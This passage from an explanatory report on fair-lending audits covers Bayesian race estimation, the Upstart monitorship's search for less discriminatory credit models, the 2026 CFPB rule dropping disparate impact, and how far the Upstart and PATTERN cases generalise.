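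The standard method for estimating applicants' race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each racial group. It multiplies each share by the proportion of that group who live in the applicant's neighbourhood, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, and that 0.2% of Black people and 0.05% of others live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.002 = 0.0012 for Black people and 0.4 × 0.0005 = 0.0002 for others, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 0.0012 / 0.0014, or 86%. An analyst can then give the application a weight of 0.86 when calculating the approval rate for Black applicants. If two models score the same applicants, the estimates are the same for both, which makes the comparison fairer, although the measured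 gap in approval rates between groups may still be too large or too small.

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) announced after the second report that the monitor had found no significant differences in price. The monitor also found no quantitative evidence that any variable in the model was a close proxy for race or another protected characteristic. But Relman Colfax (2024) identified approval disparities for Black applicants. These findings are compatible, because only applicants who get an offer receive a price, and many variables that are each weakly related to race can together produce an approval gap.

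Upstart replied that it was working to improve its models, according to *Upstart says it's improving its AI models* in National Mortgage News. It called the disparities an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores, and described its own model as among the fairest in the market. Even if other lenders have larger gaps, Upstart may still be able to reduce its own.

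### The search for a less discriminatory model

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. A lender can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, but must adopt a less discriminatory alternative if one would reasonably meet that need. For its third report, published in September 2022, the monitor therefore tested Upstart's model for adverse effects and then looked for alternatives.

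Equally accurate models can approve different people, so a tester can train variants without certain variables, or with a penalty for gaps between groups, and compare their accuracy and approval rates with those of the model in use. The tester needs access to the training data and the means to build new models, so a log of past versions is not enough.

Relman Colfax, the monitor, found an alternative to Upstart's model that it thought would probably have been viable. But Upstart updated the model before Relman Colfax finished its analysis, so the monitor no longer recommended that alternative and instead recommended that Upstart apply the same search methods to its current model and to future updates. With a log, the monitor would have known that the version it tested was out of date, but it could not have determined from the log whether the alternative would still work.

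The parties then disagreed about how much accuracy an alternative may lose. Relman Colfax explains in the final report that the monitor had proposed accounting for the uncertainty in every model's performance. In a hypothetical example, the current model has an AUC of 0.750, the alternative has an AUC of 0.747, and the margin of error for the difference is 0.005. The measured loss could easily be due to chance, so it is a weak reason to reject an alternative with a smaller approval gap.

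This counts uncertainty in the replacement's favor, whereas a non-inferiority test counts it against the replacement. With few test cases, the margin of error would be wide, and even a clearly less accurate model might seem comparable. Setting a maximum acceptable loss of accuracy before the search would avoid both problems, though a company and its critics may not agree on one.

In a joint statement, Upstart and the two groups reported that the company had adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. Upstart rejected the proposed alternative because it would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". It offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate this claim. The monitorship ended without agreement on the point, so neither alternative is supported by a test that both sides accepted.

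| Evidence on Upstart | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Version records | The model changed before the tests in the third report were complete |
| Applicants' data and loan results | Lower approval rates for Black applicants; no significant price differences; no close stand-ins for race |
| Building and running models | A probably viable alternative with smaller disparities |

### Fair-lending rules since 2026

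The legal basis for this kind of search has since weakened. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July.

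The CFPB's rule removed an "effects test" that had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026). It followed an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. By the time the rule appeared, the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

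Disparate impact still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and the rule doesn't change state laws. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the largest effects elsewhere, including in personal loans, which the imaginary lender makes. If version 4.0 lowered group B's approval rate but the lender didn't intend to discriminate, the CFPB would no longer ask whether a fairer model was available.

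The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, doesn't permit tests based on effects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether judges will accept this reading. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, says that courts may well reject the bureau's final rule.

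If the rule stands, the reasons and rejected options recorded in a transition log could matter more in federal cases, because they can be evidence of intent. But lenders will also have less incentive to measure group results or look for alternatives, so their logs may contain less of this evidence.

### How far the two cases can be generalised

These cases are unusually well documented because a law required the PATTERN reviews and their publication, and Upstart agreed to appoint a monitor jointly with its critics. Companies that expect embarrassing results are probably less likely to agree to this, so Upstart's results may be better than a typical lender's. Neither review was wholly independent. The National Institute of Justice had hired PATTERN's developers and is part of the department that owns the tool, and Upstart was a party to the agreement that governed its monitor.

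PATTERN has at most 15 items per tool and a published points table, so anyone with a prisoner's record can recalculate the score by hand. Upstart's model is proprietary and changes too often for reviewers to keep up with in a long review. The share of people who changed level in PATTERN therefore does not indicate how many decisions would change when a lender retrains a machine-learning model.

PATTERN's errors went undetected through consultation, expert review and formal approval, until people with access to the code and data checked them. Similar errors could easily go undetected in systems that outsiders cannot examine, but two cases are too few to show how common such errors are.
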